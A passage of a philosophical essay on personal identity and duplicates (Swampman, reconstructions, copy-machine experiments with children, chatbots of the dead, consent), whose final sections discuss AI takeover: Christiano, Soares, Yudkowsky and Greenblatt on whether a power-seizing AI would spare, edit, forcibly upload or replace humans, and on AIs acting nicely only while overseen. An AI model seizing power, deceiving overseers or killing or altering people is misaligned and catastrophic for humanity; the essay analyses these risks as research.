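Van Inwagen was also willing to defend the stranger claim that a man whom God had reassembled would have no memories and speak no language, although he would seem to have memories and to speak. The philosopher Donald Davidson drew a similar conclusion in 1987 from a thought experiment that Millikan (2014) quotes in *On Swampkinds*. Lightning strikes a swamp, reduces Davidson's body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his physical replica. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson says that it "can't recognize my friends", since it has never met them. He also doesn't see how it can mean anything by the sounds it makes or have any thoughts.

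If Davidson is right, a perfect likeness of Anna might not even be able to remember Ben, let alone be Anna. Some philosophers, whom *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls Swampman intuitionists, have the opposite intuition, that a creature formed in this way would have thoughts about things. Their view is convincing for some mental states, because if Swampman burned his hand, he would surely be in pain and want it to stop. It is harder to believe that he could think about Davidson's friends in particular, because nothing connects him to them rather than to exact duplicates of them on the far side of the universe.

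The best reply on behalf of a reconstruction is that, unlike Swampman, it has a causal connection to the people it names. Anna's letters mention Ben because she met him, and the builder uses those letters. When the reconstruction says "Ben", its use of the name traces back to him through a chain of uses like those Kripke described.

But this reply covers only what is in the records. Suppose the builder has to invent part of Anna's childhood and happens to invent the broken vase. The reconstruction then has an accurate apparent memory that the accident played no part in producing. For that one memory, it is in Swampman's position. Missing information therefore makes the causal problem worse, because a guess has no causal link to Anna's past even when it is right.

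### Chalmers on reconstruction

Chalmers is more hopeful. His 2010 paper discusses what he calls reconstructive uploading, which means building an emulation of a person from records such as brain scans taken during the person's life, medical data, genetic material, video, writings and the testimony of others. He thinks a superintelligence could reconstruct much of a person from these records, because the structure of human beings limits what the person could have been like. He then asks whether a reconstruction whose mind worked just as Einstein's did would be Einstein. A pessimist would say that at best it is as if a copy of Einstein had survived, while an optimist would say that it is as if Einstein had woken from a long coma.

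To support the optimist, Chalmers compares reconstruction with ordinary uploading. If the records are detailed brain scans, the main difference is the delay. Someone who believes that Anna would survive a destructive scan can hardly think that she dies if the file is stored for a century before it is used. Chalmers thinks much the same options apply when the information comes from other sources, so people who accept uploading can't easily reject a perfect reconstruction. People who think a destructive scan kills the person can reject both. Chalmers himself is unsure. If survival depends on something beyond the physical and mental facts, he doesn't know whether reconstruction would preserve it.

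Chalmers also raises an objection. Suppose Anna had an identical twin whose brain scan was exactly like hers. A reconstruction of Anna would also be, in effect, a reconstruction of her twin, who is not Anna. The reconstruction would look more like a new twin waking up than like Anna coming back. A defender can answer that what matters is whose scan the builder used. But as Chalmers says, it isn't easy to see how choosing one of two identical scans over the other could result in a different person.

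Kaplan's example of identical portraits of twins makes this answer less odd. Each portrait is of the twin who sat for it, and a reconstruction could likewise be *of* the person whose file the builder used. But a portrait of Anna isn't Anna, so the defender still has to show that a reconstruction of her would be more than a likeness.

Real twins have different brains, so detailed scans would tell them apart. Thin records are far more likely to fit more than one person. A bundle of polite thank-you letters, for example, might fit Anna, her sister and thousands of other women equally well.

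### Three cases

The table shows how the main positions on substitutes apply to a close reconstruction, a loose one, and new humans grown from stored genomes. In each case, Anna is dead and whoever replaces her is conscious and flourishing.

| | Only the original will do | A duplicate is as good as the original | It matters only that there be people of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close reconstruction | Only if a person can survive through records | Yes, to the extent that it matches her | Yes |
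| Loose reconstruction | No | No, though it has a little of what matters | Yes |
| New humans from stored genomes | No | No | Yes |

A close reconstruction would need records such as old brain scans, Anna's genome and decades of video, detailed enough that the builder had to guess very little. Theories of identity on which Anna would not survive a destructive scan also rule out her surviving through reconstruction, while those on which she would survive the scan might allow it. Ben therefore has no more reason to count on a reconstruction than on an emulation, and some reason to count on it less, because the builder has to guess. Someone who accepts Parfit's view can welcome a reconstruction as nearly as good as survival, since Parfit allowed psychological continuity to have any cause, even an unreliable one.

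A loose reconstruction might have Anna's turns of phrase, her opinions and a set of invented memories. Even the theories of identity that most readily count a copy as the original person require a good match to her psychology, so the reconstruction isn't Anna. It may preserve a few of her memories and intentions, but it lacks most of what Parfit thought mattered.

Someone who only wants there to be flourishing people can accept the loose reconstruction, but has no reason to value its likeness to Anna. The likeness could even be a drawback, because a woman who discovered that a builder had guessed at half her childhood memories might be less happy than one who had never believed she was Anna.

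A person grown from a stored genome would start life with no memories of anyone. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* estimates that specifying every connection in the cortex would take 100,000 to a million times more information than the genome can hold. The genome contains rules for growing a brain, and the details depend on development and experience. A girl grown from Anna's genome would be a different person from Anna, like an identical twin born much later. She could learn about Ben from Anna's diary, but only as any other reader would.

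So neither Ben nor a follower of Parfit could accept her in Anna's place. Someone who only wants there to be humans could accept her more easily than a reconstruction running on a computer, because she would clearly be human and there would be no special reason to doubt her consciousness. A person attached to humanity as a single lineage might still ask how the genome became a child. But anyone who wanted only a flourishing human population could use a stranger's genome just as well as Anna's, and would not need Anna's letters.

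## What people accept as a substitute, and whether their acceptance settles it

Grau predicted that most people would find it disturbing if a duplicate took a friend's place. Nobody can run that experiment, but psychologists have run smaller ones with toys and hamsters, and pollsters have asked adults about mind uploads and chatbots that imitate the dead.

### Toys and goblets

For *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed three- to six-year-olds a machine that seemed to copy any object. It was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped a matching object into it. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the children didn't prefer an ordinary toy to its copy. But when the object was the toy or blanket they took to bed every night, a quarter of them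 refused to let the machine copy it, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back afterwards.

This is good evidence that attachment to one particular thing starts early and doesn't depend on philosophical argument. The copies looked the same as the originals, so the children weren't choosing by looks. But some may have suspected that the machine made mistakes, which would matter more in a beloved blanket than in a toy car.

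In a second experiment, the machine copied a metal goblet. Hood and Bloom told six-year-olds either that the goblet was special because it was silver or that it had once belonged to the Queen. The children thought the silver goblet and its copy were worth the same, but they tended to value the Queen's goblet above its copy. This is weaker evidence of attachment to a particular thing, because a child who values anything the Queen owned might happily trade one royal goblet for another, like the collector who wanted any guitar that Hendrix had played.

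The University of Bristol also describes a girl called Laurel, who lost a toy called Mouse in a park. A stranger knitted her a new one from a photograph. Laurel spotted the difference and was still delighted with the new toy, but she never became as attached to it.

Hood and Bloom suggest that people treat such objects as having an invisible essence, and that the same habit makes many adults reluctant to wear a murderer's clothes. If Ben prefers Anna to her duplicate only because he thinks she has this kind of essence, his preference may rest on a mistake. But the experiments don't show that this is the only possible reason for his preference. Someone can care about the fact that the murderer wore the jumper, or that the child slept with the blanket, without believing that this left anything behind in the object.

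### Hamsters, scientists and robots

*Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), by Hood, Bloom and Thalia Gjersoe, reports a later version of the experiment with a live hamster. Hood describes the procedure in a HuffPost article. The experimenters told five- and six-year-olds that the hamster had a marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken back tooth. They whispered each child's name in its ear and showed it a picture the child had drawn, and then the child tickled it. The machine buzzed and produced a second hamster, which was actually a sibling of the first.

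About a third of the children said the machine had failed and the second hamster had none of the first one's special properties. The rest thought properties had carried over, but were more likely to say this of the marble and the tooth than of the memories. About half the children doubted that the two hamsters would share memories, according to Scientific American's *Children's Intuitions on Mind-Body Dualism Emerge Early*. About 70 percent doubted it when the experimenters introduced the first hamster by name, as Dax.

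A child might reasonably deny that the second hamster remembered being tickled, because nobody had tickled it. Hood replies that children didn't show the same bias when the machine copied a video camera. But a camera only has to store a picture. Remembering being tickled may require having been tickled, as Davidson would say about Swampman, so a child could treat the two cases differently without believing that minds are separate from bodies.

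Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, ran a written version with adults. Participants read about a machine that never fails, which scans every atom of a thing and builds an identical copy from new material. They then rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), whether the copy had each of six physical properties, such as a scar, and six mental ones, such as a fear of the cruel lab intern. When the thing copied was a robot, the "mental" properties included the ability to solve a mathematical puzzle. The table gives the average ratings.

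| What the machine copied | Participants | Physical properties | Mental properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hamster with a name | 98 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| A hamster without a name | 58 | 5.63 | 4.45 |
| A human scientist | 67 | 6.26 | 4.92 |
| A robot | 55 | 5.93 | 5.94 |

The point about Swampman can explain some of this gap, because one of the mental properties was that the hamster vividly remembered his sister, and the copy has never had a sister. It probably can't explain all of it, because another property was simply that the hamster reacted to his name, and participants rated the six mental properties similarly.

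In another experiment, 73 people did the task while remembering a code. The gap between the physical and mental ratings for the copy was 0.90 points when the code was "1234567" and 1.77 points when it was "n63#m1Q". Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that people separate minds from bodies by default and partly correct themselves when they have enough attention to do so. The gap also shrank when the machine rebuilt a creature from its original molecules, although van Inwagen argued that having the same atoms isn't enough to bring anyone back.

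These results fit Parfit's explanation that people fear the teletransporter because most of us believe, without noticing, in a further fact about ourselves. They are less useful for deciding whether the fear is justified, since a first reaction isn't wrong just because it is quick. The participants also weren't asked whether they would accept the copy in place of the original. They rated what the copy was like, and Ben could give Anna's duplicate a 7 for every property and still want Anna.

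### Philosophers on teletransporters and uploads

Philosophers have had more time to correct their first reactions, and they still disagree. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in late 2020 (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Of the 7,685 they invited, 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. The figures below combine those who accepted an answer with those who leaned towards it, and leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough.

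| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

About 1,600 people answered the teletransporter question and about 1,000 answered the uploading question. Uploading may have been less accepted partly because it also raises doubt about whether the upload would be conscious. On a separate question, only 39.2 percent of respondents thought that some future AI systems would be conscious.

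The survey also suggests that people who hold a psychological view of personal identity don't always accept copies. On another question, 705 philosophers favoured a psychological view, but only 555 said that someone would survive the teletransporter, so at least 150 of the 705 didn't choose survival. Some may have skipped the teletransporter question, and others may think that psychological continuity must have its normal cause for a person to survive.

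We can't tell from these figures how many philosophers would accept a duplicate. Someone who agrees with Parfit could answer "death", or refuse to choose, and still think that having a Replica is about as good as surviving. We also can't tell from the figures who is right. Bourget and Chalmers say they aren't claiming that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on it.

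### Chatbots of the dead

Members of the public are more likely to have met this issue through chatbots. *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones* (Mundell, 2026) describes services such as HereAfter AI, Project December and Séance AI, which turn a dead person's photos and messages into something that relatives can talk to. Most people seem not to want this. Willful, a Canadian company that sells online wills, found that 76 percent of Ontarians wouldn't want a partner turned into a chatbot after death, and only 6 percent said they would want to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one (*Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one*, Now Toronto). In a US survey by Iwasaki, described in De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent*, 59 percent of respondents opposed their own digital resurrection.

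People who have tried the technology can be much warmer about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?* (2026) describes a study in which 16 participants were "largely positive" about talking to such bots. The sample is small, and people willing to try a bot of someone they have lost are probably not typical mourners.

But enjoying a bot is different from accepting it as a substitute. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) quotes users of a chatbot service who had made bots of the dead. One said that a bot of the family dog "made me miss her". Another compared the practice to talking at a grave, and a widow who talks at her husband's grave doesn't think the stone has replaced him. Other users worried that the bot would overwrite their real memories. Something similar could happen to Ben, who might gradually come to use "Anna"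 as a name for the duplicate.

### Letting each person decide

Since a carer may have to act before everyone agrees, one suggestion is to go by each person's own view. The carer would offer a copy only to people who would count it as survival, and would keep everyone else alive in the ordinary way. Doctors do something similar when they respect a patient's religious refusal of treatment without deciding whether her religion is true.

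It is hard to believe that Anna's view settles whether the copy is her, as an ambitious version of this idea claims. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* quotes a thought experiment of Williams's about a man called Charles, who claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes. Everything he says that historians can check is right, and the rest is plausible. Williams replied that Charles's brother Robert might make the same claims. They couldn't both be Fawkes, because they are two different men, so sincere conviction can't be enough to make someone Fawkes. Similarly, if Anna's belief that she will wake up as the emulation could make it true, it would have to make it true of both emulations when a technician starts two.

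More plausibly, Anna's view settles only what a carer may do to her, and it settles this even though she might be wrong. She decides about the scanner for the same reason she decides about surgery.

Anna might well be wrong that she would survive a destructive scan. In the survey, about 35 percent of philosophers answered that people survive the teletransporter and about 40 percent that they don't, so at least a third of them are wrong whichever answer is right. John Stuart Mill thought that if a man is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, an official could pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Likewise, if Anna wants to live and agrees to the scan only because she thinks she will survive it, a carer who knew it would kill her ought to stop her.

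Mill's official knows that the bridge is unsafe, but no carer knows whether being scanned would amount to Anna's death. A carer who overrules her replaces her guess about her own life with his. That is a good reason to leave the decision to her, provided she understands how disputed the question is, but not a reason to encourage her to be scanned, least of all if she is healthy.

If Parfit is right that whether someone has survived can be an empty question, there may be no fact for Anna to be wrong about, and her own attitude looks like a better guide. Other people might still criticise that attitude. In 2025, Karpus and Strasser drew on Parfit to suggest when people could "(and should)" see digital replicas as genuine extensions of themselves. If they are right about the "should", Anna could be making a mistake by refusing to see a replica that way.

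Anna might also think that an emulation would be her, but refuse it because she doesn't want to live on. In the survey of philosophers, 41.3 percent of those who answered said they wouldn't choose immortality. The young Chinese respondents in *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality* (2025) had mixed feelings about digital immortality and were most negative about the physical kind. So someone who refuses a copy doesn't necessarily believe that copies are other people.

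Anna might also think that the copy would be somebody else and want one anyway, to keep Ben company. The rule as stated wouldn't allow this. That seems too strict if the only objection is that she wouldn't survive, but the carer would also be creating a new person for Ben's benefit, and Anna can't agree to that on the new person's behalf.

### Approval after copying

If a carer makes a copy of Anna first and asks the copy afterwards, she will probably say that she is glad. Her answer is not evidence that she is Anna, because an accurate copy would say the same either way.

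A rule of probability shows how little her answer is worth as evidence of survival:

odds after hearing the answer = odds before × (chance of that answer if she is Anna ÷ chance of that answer if she isn't)

If a copy is equally likely to be grateful whether or not it is Anna, its gratitude doesn't change the odds that it is Anna. A carer who thought there was a 30 percent chance that the copy would be Anna should still think so even if a thousand copies were grateful.

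Polls could mislead in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people are divided on uploading in the same proportions as the philosophers in the survey, and only the 275 who consider it survival upload. A century later, the other 725 are dead. A poll of the emulations might show near-unanimous agreement that people survive uploading, even though nobody had learned anything new about whether they do.

What the copy says is still evidence of Anna's opinions, since the copy starts out with them. A copy of a determined doubter might insist that she was someone else, and that wouldn't prove anything about identity either. What the copy says is also evidence of how her own life is going, but a good life for the copy doesn't justify what the carer did to Anna. Similarly, Mariette may be very glad her mother, Mary, didn't wait to conceive, but most people still think Mary should have waited.

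Complaints deserve more attention than thanks. If the copy wishes that nobody had made her, the carer has made someone miserable, whoever she is.

Approval counts for even less if the maker can choose it. A builder who reconstructs Anna from her letters could guess that she would have approved. Zohny (2025) warns that companies could use a dead person's digital double to promote products or ideas that the person would have opposed. A company with that much control over Anna's double could also make it say that Anna is pleased to be back.

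### People who can't answer

A carer can't ask a dead person for her consent. Today's chatbots aren't serious candidates for *being* the people they imitate, so the current debate about consent is mostly about who may use a dead person's records and attribute new statements to her, rather than about whether she survives.

*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) reports an influential proposal by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska. They argue that nobody should make a chatbot of a dead person without informed consent, ideally from that person while alive and otherwise at least from the next of kin. They also want consent from whoever will talk to it, which would be important for Ben. Anna may count an emulation as herself, and her view can give a carer a reason to run it, but it can't oblige Ben to accept the emulation as Anna.

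In real cases, people's participation in their own recreation ranges from full to none. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares the case of Michael Bommer, who worked with the company Eternos on his own likeness before he died, with that of Joshua Barbeau, who used Project December to create a chatbot of his partner after her death. In a third case, strangers circulated synthetic videos of Qiao Renliang, a dead Chinese celebrity, and his family objected.

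Even consent like Bommer's may not cover everything that later happens to a likeness. As Shi and DiFranzo point out, it can move to a new model, pass to relatives or reach an audience the person never had in mind. They examined the public pages of 93 products, including memorial sites and voice-cloning tools. They found little information about consent or authority for 82 of the products, and little about how anyone could object for the same number. Some companies may have safeguards they don't advertise.

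*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), which is about duplicates of Holocaust witnesses, raises the possibility that nobody can truly consent to being duplicated, just as nobody can truly consent to being a slave. The comparison seems exaggerated for a chatbot. It is stronger for a conscious emulation that somebody else owns, particularly if the emulation is a new person who never agreed to anything.

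Others make consent less central. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, start from harm and proportionality, and treat permission to use someone's information as one of several values whose weight depends on the setting. *A Right to Be Left Dead* supports a narrow legal right against unauthorised reanimation, which would give way to critical interests of the living when necessary. In contrast, around 40 percent of Iwasaki's respondents found no kind of digital resurrection socially acceptable, even with the dead person's consent.

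Many people die without leaving instructions, so any rule about consent needs a default. For chatbots of the dead, the sensible default is not to make one, because most people seem not to want one made of them and the dead lose little without one. The default for a conscious copy is much harder to choose. Doctors treat an unconscious woman without waiting for her permission because they assume she would want to live. Refusing to make a copy of Anna is like leaving that woman untreated if the copy would be Anna, but if it would be somebody else, making it creates a new person with Anna's name and memories. To choose a default, the carer therefore needs a view about whether the copy would be Anna, which is the question that relying on people's wishes was meant to avoid.

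The carer could try to predict what Anna would have said, but even the best of Park and colleagues' simulations often mispredicted people's survey answers. A prediction that unreliable is a poor basis for deciding whether to destroy someone's preserved brain in a scanner.

An infant has never had a view about being copied, and the adults who raise her will influence the one she eventually forms. A carer who raised her among contented emulations could be fairly sure she would approve, but her approval would prove about as little as a copy's approval would. Her parents can agree to surgery for her, but usually because almost everyone accepts that it would benefit her. A psychological theory of survival doesn't help them much, because she has few memories or intentions for a copy to continue. The carer can wait until she is old enough to answer if she is healthy, but if she is dying, the carer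 has to decide without any wish of hers to follow.

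## Whether an AI's care would attach to the people who exist

The carer considered so far wanted to do right by Anna but was unsure how. An AI that had taken power from humans might not even want to do right by her. A very small amount of goodwill towards her could still be enough to keep her alive. But if the AI only wanted some people, or something like people, to exist, the same goodwill might go to a substitute.

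### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were unjustifiably confident about how an AI able to take over the world would treat humans. He read them as claiming that it would almost certainly care so little about humans that it would kill them and use their atoms for something else. He gave about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill billions of people.

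Christiano began with how people treat cows. People care a little that actual cows get what they want, and they try not to help in ways the cows would find perverse if they understood them. People also like having cows around, but some "highly optimized cow-shaped objects" might satisfy that taste better. Christiano called this care about whatever weak agents happen to exist "kindness", and measured it by the share of an agent's resources that it would spend helping them get what they want. He thought humanity's share was well over a millionth. If an AI's share was a billionth, he didn't think humans would have to die at all.

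One objection is that kindness is a human quirk, like art. Christiano replied that if we predicted AIs would enjoy art, we would be picking a trait because we happen to have it, whereas any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it. Humans are the only example we have, and they turned out to be a little kind. This is a fair reply to the charge of picking the trait after the fact, but it rests on one example, and the evidence from that example is mixed. People who later discussed the exchange pointed out that humans spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them.

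Soares preferred the word "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other associations. He accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents, in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that the AI would do it in the right way. It might grant everybody's wishes, with the result that only people who wished very carefully might survive. It might also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up and acquire different ones.

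Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An agent can therefore do nothing to satisfy a slight preference if it could use the same resources for something it likes better.

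Christiano answered that ordinary people consult those they are trying to help. If the aliens said that they would hate the proposed help, most people would try something else, without needing a complete theory of what the aliens would want after ideal reflection. Soares was more worried about a series of steps, each of which the aliens endorsed, that led to an outcome they would have rejected at the start. This is a real danger, but it applies only to people who are still alive to take the steps.

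Soares said the conversation had made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them, and he now put the probability at 1 in 1,000 or more. He also considered adding a footnote to his statements that everyone would die, saying that somebody might later run a stored copy of a person's brain. Christiano agreed that this possibility mattered if an AI's kindness was as small as a trillionth. He also conceded that an AI would stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

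### Whom the kindness covers

Christiano plainly meant "whatever weak agents happen to exist" to refer to the agents already there, because he treated killing existing agents to make way for something better as a case where kindness had disappeared. The wording alone seems to allow replacements, since if an AI killed everyone and bred contented successors, the successors would then be the weak agents that existed.

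His kindness matches reading (d) from earlier, which covers everyone actually alive now, whether or not the AI knows who they are. The difference is that (d) was about people flourishing, whereas Christiano wanted them to get what they want. If Gx means "x gets what x wants", an AI that is kind in his sense has this want:

- W[∀x(x is actually a weak agent existing now → Gx)]

As with (d), the AI has to keep the original list, including anyone on it who later dies. Then no newcomer can take Anna's place, however happy. An emulation of Anna could satisfy the AI's want if it was Anna. But even then the AI would have a reason not to scan her, because she might not want to be scanned. If she refuses, her refusal counts against the scan whichever theory of identity is correct, so this kind of care protects her better than a want for her to flourish.

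Soares's examples of the wishes and the baby are about G, or what it takes for Anna to get what she wants. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, raised a problem with the list. He expected that after much reflection he would no longer give special consideration to beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could have been alive instead. An AI might similarly start to care about an idealised human and find existing people a poor likeness. He speculated that a language model's ideal might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text.

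If Habryka is right, an AI could begin with de re care for everyone alive and reason its way to caring only that people of the right kind exist. He compared this to the way people stopped caring about the gods once they understood the world better. The comparison gives his conclusion little support, since people lost interest in the gods mainly because they decided the gods didn't exist, and reflection won't show that Anna doesn't exist. His broader point was that ideas such as "agent" and "preference" may turn out to be confused. Parfit thought something similar about personal identity, but a follower of Parfit would still want someone who continues Anna and would not accept a stranger in her place.

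Christiano replied that hardly anybody is impartial between existing creatures and merely possible ones, and he doubted that reflection would remove 99 percent of people's kindness towards those who exist. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, thought that on reflection he might choose to stop existing if the resources could do more good elsewhere. But he expected that most people would still want to preserve anyone who didn't want to stop existing. All three were predicting the result of a process nobody has been through. Cohen's defence of keeping what already has value at least shows that a reflective person needn't become impartial between Anna and a possible replacement.

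### Care that other preferences distort

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in the 2025 online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose for the sake of argument that an AI has picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want". The preference is one among millions or billions, but the AI still spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They think even this would probably go badly, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one.

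They compare an AI that wanted to preserve humans to human conservationists. People who want to preserve nature might still, if they had the power, get rid of mosquitoes that kill children. They might at least make parasitic larvae anaesthetise the animals they eat alive. They want to preserve nature, but they also have other wishes about what it should be like. Similarly, the AI would probably want to change humans in some ways.

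Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples of how slight care could go wrong, which they offer as illustrations and not as predictions:

- The AI lets humanity grow and change, but steers the changes until people have become what the AI prefers.
- It governs forever by the values of the 2020s, even after people have outgrown them.
- It counts nearly all living things as people, and builds a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous animals.
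- It can't spare much matter for humans, so it digitises everyone's brain and leaves the emulations alone in a simulated world. The first of them to master that world become its dictators until the stars die out.

In most of these outcomes, the AI hasn't replaced Anna with a stranger. If it edits her gradually, she may well still be Anna, but with a character that suits the AI and that she would once have hated. If it digitises her, and an emulation can be the person scanned, she is alive under a dictatorship. So de re care isn't enough to protect her, because an AI that would accept no substitute for Anna could still ruin her life through what it wanted for her.

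The best reply is that some kinds of care include protection against edits. If the AI wants Anna to get what she wants, changing her against her will defeats the AI's own aim. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the AI might change her wants first and then satisfy the new ones. To prevent this, the AI would have to care about what she wants before any editing. That is a more exact requirement, and they insist that the right kind of care is a narrow target. But even a narrow target may be easy to hit if something guides the AI towards it. Christiano pointed out that developers train AIs to imitate people and to do what people like, and in much of what people write about helping each other, "please stop" is a reason to stop.

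It isn't clear how useful that guidance is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can act nicely 95 percent of the time without being 95 percent nice, because very different motives can produce the same behaviour while humans are in charge. They think it should be possible in principle to build an AI whose goal refers to humanity in particular, and to whatever those creatures are trying to do, without anyone listing all human values. But they don't think today's training methods could realistically produce one. Such an AI would have a form of de re care for humanity, though not necessarily for Anna.

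An AI might also spare Anna without caring about her, because it follows a rule against killing or altering people without their consent. The rule wouldn't give the AI any reason to rescue her from a flood, but it would forbid both the scan and the edits.

### The price of keeping people alive

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates what would happen if AIs that go badly against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people now alive would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are best read as laying out his reasoning.

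The largest risk he sees is industrial growth. AIs that built factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart, and humans would die unless the AIs made an effort to keep them alive. That effort would probably delay the AIs by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. They would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

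Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to make this effort, either because they cared or because somebody with power would reward them for it. He sees about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs might be impatient, might be racing each other, or might never get around to such a tiny priority. Multiplying 85 percent by 80 percent gives a 68 percent chance that they would make the effort, which he rounds to 70. He then allows for AIs with stronger motives and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, and ends up with about a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity.

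The takeover itself could also kill many people, and a few AIs might actively want to kill or remake humans. Greenblatt combines all the risks as follows:

- In the 25 percent of cases where humanity goes extinct, everyone dies.
- In the other 75 percent, about 35 percent of people die.
- The average is 25 percent + (75 percent × 35 percent), or about 51 percent.

The burden on the AI depends on what it keeps. The table starts with the most burdensome option. The first three rows follow Greenblatt, and the last comes from a comment by Vladimir Nesov under his post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*.

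| What the AI keeps | Share of its resources | Does Anna survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth and the people on it | Probably under a billionth | Yes |
| Living people in a shelter, without the Earth | Less than that | Yes |
| Emulations of everyone | Perhaps a trillionth | Only if an emulation can be the person scanned |
| Genetic data and archives, to make humans later | Presumably less again | No |

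Even these tiny shares are large amounts. Nesov estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. A billionth of that is four galaxies, and a trillionth is 0.004 of a galaxy, or 400 million stars if a galaxy has 100 billion.

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that an agent that cares slightly about something won't necessarily devote a small share of its resources to it. If a peach is worth $5 to you and an apple is worth 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1 percent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred a living Earth to a dead one might still prefer another galaxy to either. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. That definition makes his estimate consistent, but it doesn't establish how likely an AI is to care in that way. He thinks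 such caring is fairly natural, since even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought this was a fact about humans that wouldn't carry over to AIs trained by trial and error.

Which row an AI would choose also depends on what it cares about. An AI that only wants humanity to continue has a reason to choose the row that takes the fewest resources. An AI that wants Anna herself to continue can't go below the third row, or below the second if emulations aren't the people who were scanned.

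In Nesov's least resource-intensive option, a superintelligence would skip emulation and restart humanity later "from mere genetic data", with AIs posing as the first human society and internet archives supplying the culture. He writes that this "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity." By "the future of humanity" he means all the minds and developments that originate in today's civilisation, so he is writing about humanity as a lineage. He suggests that AIs might feel about us as we would about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which we probably wouldn't let die out if saving it took almost no resources.

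We could save an octopus civilisation without minding which octopuses were in it. A participant in the 2023 exchange observed that people work hard to protect endangered species but do almost nothing about what the individual animals want. People often cite conservation as an example of the strong caring slightly about the weak, but it is mostly care for kinds or lineages. If AIs cared about us in that way, Anna could reasonably hope that humans would still exist in a thousand years, but she would have less reason to hope that she herself would be alive next week.

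### Forced uploads and humans made later

Greenblatt's estimates depend on what he counts as death. He counts uploading someone as death unless she consented or would be fine with it on reflection. He also counts altering someone without informed consent, if the change turns her into an extremely different person or she would consider it as bad as dying.

Suppose an AI scans Anna, Ben and Clara, destroying their brains, and runs accurate emulations of all three. Anna had agreed. Ben had refused and would have kept refusing however long he thought about it. Clara had also refused, but would have changed her mind after a few weeks' thought. Under Greenblatt's rule, the AI has killed only Ben.

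Greenblatt's rule lets him make a forecast without first solving the problem of personal identity, and it gives weight to each person's own view. But it doesn't establish who has survived. If people are living animals, all three are dead. If an accurate emulation is the person scanned, all three are alive, and the AI has seriously wronged Ben without killing him. Soares said in 2023 that most people he met doubted that an upload would be them. If they would still doubt it on reflection, an AI that forcibly uploaded everyone would count as having killed most of humanity under Greenblatt's rule.

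The reflection also has to be the original person's. An accurate copy is likely to approve of having been made, whoever it is, so asking Ben's emulation wouldn't show that Ben would have agreed. Greenblatt does count the upload as death if the person isn't fine with it because she strongly dislikes what happens to her afterwards. In that case, the emulation's unhappiness is evidence about whether the original person would have agreed, though its happiness wouldn't be.

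He counts a takeover as causing extinction only if it leads to every human being dead within 300 years. He excludes cases in which an AI later simulates separate humans, or makes human-like beings, "which aren't really downstream of currently living humans". He doesn't argue for this exclusion, but it follows from what he is trying to measure. Otherwise, if an AI killed everyone and simulated one village a thousand years later, humanity would count as having survived. The simulated villagers might have good lives, but the takeover would still have killed Anna.

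To someone who only wanted there to be humans, though, the village would make up for part of the loss, and Greenblatt's 25 percent would overstate how often the worst happens. The word "downstream" also leaves some cases unclear, such as people grown from stored genomes, who would derive partly from the living but would appear only after everyone alive today had died.

### What training might instil

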